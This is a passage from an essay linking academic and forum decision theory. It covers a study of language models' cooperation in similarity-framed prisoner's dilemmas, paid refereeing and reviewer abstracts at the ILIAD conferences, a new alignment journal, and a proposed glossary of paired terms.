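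When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When they did, six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

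Many models treated the score, s, as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice as they did. They usually assumed that it would otherwise defect, which gives

V(cooperate) = s × 2 + (1 − s) × 0 = 2s

V(defect) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 1 = 1

so cooperation is better above 50%. A few assumed instead that the other agent would otherwise do the opposite, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example with the same payoffs, where cooperation is better only above 75%. One of Claude's answers at 80% similarity even gave their two values, 1.6 and 1.4.

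Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. In equilibrium, everyone follows the same strategy, and no player would gain by changing it if each other player would make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players choose the strategy that is best for them if everyone follows it. In this prisoner's dilemma, when b is above one half, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how models behave. They do not claim that this behavior is rational, and they accept that a causal decision theorist would defect however similar the players were.

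They then told the models that the similarity score came from one of ten sources. One was agreement on the Newcomb-like questions, and two were random (die rolls and coin tosses). The source made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that scores from the random sources meant nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random source gave a score of 100%.

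Finally, the researchers used 150 questions from each of four tests to measure how similar five of the models really were, then had the models play each other with those scores. In the table, the average payoff is 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates.

| Source of the similarity score | Researchers compare the answers | Models judge each other's answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
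| Newcomb-like questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Questions about decision theory led to less cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma than a personality test did, even though one would expect their answers to be the best predictor of how an agent will play. The models hardly distinguish between good and bad evidence of similarity, so this result doesn't count against the questions.

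People can use the dataset without agreeing about Newcomb's problem, which makes it useful for connecting the two literatures. Kundu and colleagues cite David Lewis as well as Yudkowsky and Soares. But Conitzer has worked closely with Oesterheld, so this reuse of the dataset stayed close to the people who wrote its questions.

The questions may also help little with the dispute over FDT. Emery Cooper reviewed those on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, setting aside some that were hard to interpret. Cooper thought that EDT, its updateless version and FDT all gave the same answer to 13 of the remaining 17. Ordinary EDT differed from the other theories on only two.

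*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the LessWrong post where Cooper commented, also includes a question that is hard to interpret. An AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Must it warn the programmer? Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, although someone who accepts EDT could also think no warning is necessary.

### Paying referees and publishing their views

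ILIAD, a series of conferences in Berkeley on the mathematics of alignment, has tested new ways of refereeing. The first conference, in August and September 2024, drew about 120 people and led to nine workshop papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers admit that they took more than eight months to release the papers. They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

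They offered to pay referees for the second conference, ODYSSEY, which took place in August 2025. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, and one referee per paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract". With an average of two and a half reviews at $300 each, a paper cost

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850

*An Alignment Journal*, a post about plans for a permanent journal, reports that the first reviews arrived promptly but referees were slower to reply to authors afterwards. The conference deadline may explain the prompt reviews as well as the payments do. The organisers had not yet paid the referees or asked what they thought of the payments.

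The new journal's planners intend to spend about $3,000 a paper. Under one possible scale, a referee would earn $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and bonuses for speed and for the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 30-page article such as *Cheating Death in Damascus* would earn $700 before bonuses. The planners worry that referees might dispute an editor's rating of their work and that outsiders might think researchers are pocketing charitable money. Many government employees and foreign students also can't accept payment.

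The reviewer abstracts are more promising. Each is a few paragraphs, published with the paper, that describe its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work for potential readers. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a paper by Abram Demski in the ODYSSEY proceedings. Demski tries to define a "fair" decision problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had struggled to do. He also asks when an updateless agent would leave its own decision procedure unchanged, a question he and his colleagues had answered earlier that year only under strong assumptions.

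Herrmann explains that Demski divides the world into the agent's interior, its boundary and its environment, and that a fair problem must give the agent certain ways to communicate with itself. Demski then proves that in some fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which this trust is justified.

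Herrmann is also frank about the paper's limits. The theorems need strong assumptions, including that instances of the agent can recognise each other and coordinate. Demski treats two copies that see different colours the same way as one agent who might see either colour. This suits updateless theories but not their rivals, so the framework can't easily settle which kind of theory is better. A philosopher deciding whether to read the paper would learn more from these limits than from knowing that it passed review. In the abstract, Demski credits Dai with updateless decision theory, which is rare in academic papers.

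Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract, so nobody outside the process would see the objections to a rejected paper like Armstrong's. Authors who can't get the reviewer abstract's wording changed may also withdraw their paper.

### A journal for alignment

*The Alignment Journal*, an announcement from September 2026, describes the new journal's scope and names its editors. Conitzer is on the advisory board, and Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to create infra-Bayesianism, is a senior editor. Decision theory and moral philosophy are among the subjects the editors especially welcome. They also want refutations and failed formalisations, so the journal could provide a permanent record of arguments like Mennen's reply to Demski. A charitable fund is paying for the first year. In September the editors were only starting to invite submissions and planned to open them to everyone in October, so there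 were no published papers to assess.

Philosophy may be the hardest subject for the journal to cover. On its first announcement, also called *An Alignment Journal*, a reader asked whether the journal would take very abstract philosophy, and gave Yudkowsky's report on timeless decision theory as an example of what it should include. Riedel, one of the managing editors, replied that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". He was unsure whether referees could improve such work, though he saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters. In its September announcement, the journal asks for conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". That standard would rule out a theory that lacks its central algorithm, but it should allow a paper like Levinstein and Soares's.

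The journal will also be archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal. A decision theorist will have to choose between *The Philosophical Quarterly*, where philosophers will see a paper, and a journal that philosophers may never have heard of. If the best forum work goes to the new journal, the two literatures could move further apart, although the forum work would be easier to cite. The ILIAD proceedings avoided forcing this choice by letting authors publish elsewhere before or afterwards. Another reader of the first announcement warned that it seemed to assume a LessWrong audience and might put off other academics. The managing editors agreed to make their wording more conventional.

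### Archives, searches and a glossary

The new journal will require authors to put each paper in a standard preprint archive first, and will give published papers permanent identifiers. This covers new work, but someone would still have to archive important old posts, such as Dai's from 2009. So far, archiving seems to help less than one might hope. Oesterheld and Conitzer could easily cite MIRI's reports, but Winkler's survey of Sleeping Beauty left out Armstrong's paper even though it was available as a preprint.

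Authors could check the literature before claiming that an idea is new. Slepnev's search failed because he had the wrong keywords, so an outsider would do better to ask a specialist than to search alone. This also applies to academics such as Neal.

A glossary might have helped Slepnev. In the discussion of the ILIAD proceedings, a reader complained that people use "agent" in many senses and proposed a paper comparing those senses. The organisers said they would love to publish one that covered both the academic literature and the Alignment Forum. A useful glossary for decision theory would have to explain how paired terms differ.

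| Forum term | Nearest academic term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Logical counterfactual | Counterpossible | Forum writers want a rule for choosing acts, while philosophers mostly ask what such sentences mean |
| Updateless decision theory | Cohesive decision theory | Dai's agent also chooses the output of an algorithm |
| Löbian cooperation | Program equilibrium | The academic term also covers programs that compare text or run simulations |
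| Logical uncertainty | Logical non-omniscience | Forum work concentrates on how beliefs improve in the long run |
| Anthropic reasoning | Self-locating belief | Armstrong asks what to do, while most philosophers ask what to believe |

A glossary could relate decision theories using the classification in Easwaran's paper in *Synthese*. He sorts them by the point in a causal story where each theory places the agent's imagined intervention. Standard CDT could go at the act, Spohn's version at the intention behind it, and FDT at the output of the decision function. Readers could then see what the theories have in common without having to treat them as the same. This method may work better than simply calling the two terms in each row synonyms, which would start arguments like the one over whether Meacham's theory is the same as Dai's.

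### Reasons to keep some distance

According to the ILIAD organisers, some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, repeat old work and ignore their strongest critics. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, cautious and too impressed by credentials. The organisers find "substantial truth" in many of these criticisms, so closer contact could spread both groups' faults as well as their strengths.

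The most serious danger is conformity, as in Dai's early worry that academics would drop the connection with AI risk. Riedel's remark about softness shows how a similar pressure can arise among people who know the forums well. Editors who need their journal to look rigorous have a reason to prefer a modest theorem to an important but untidy question. The first announcement warned that the journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck". The managing editors have promised to continue only if the community's feedback is positive, and to publish figures on the journal's speed and author satisfaction, though these figures won't show which questions people have stopped asking.

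Delay is easier to avoid, because authors can post a draft before submitting it to a journal, as Armstrong did. They may still spend months on revisions, but other people can use the idea in the meantime.

The value of independent work is harder to preserve, because someone who reads the standard treatment first may never think of another approach. Dai and Meacham reached similar rules from very different starting points, and philosophers and forum writers can learn from the differences. But independent attempts are informative only if someone eventually compares them, so researchers have good reason to search the literature after a first attempt and before announcing the result. Slepnev had his theorem about cooperating programs in 2010. If someone had shown him Tennenholtz's paper the following week, he would still have had the theorem and could have spent the next two years on something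 else.
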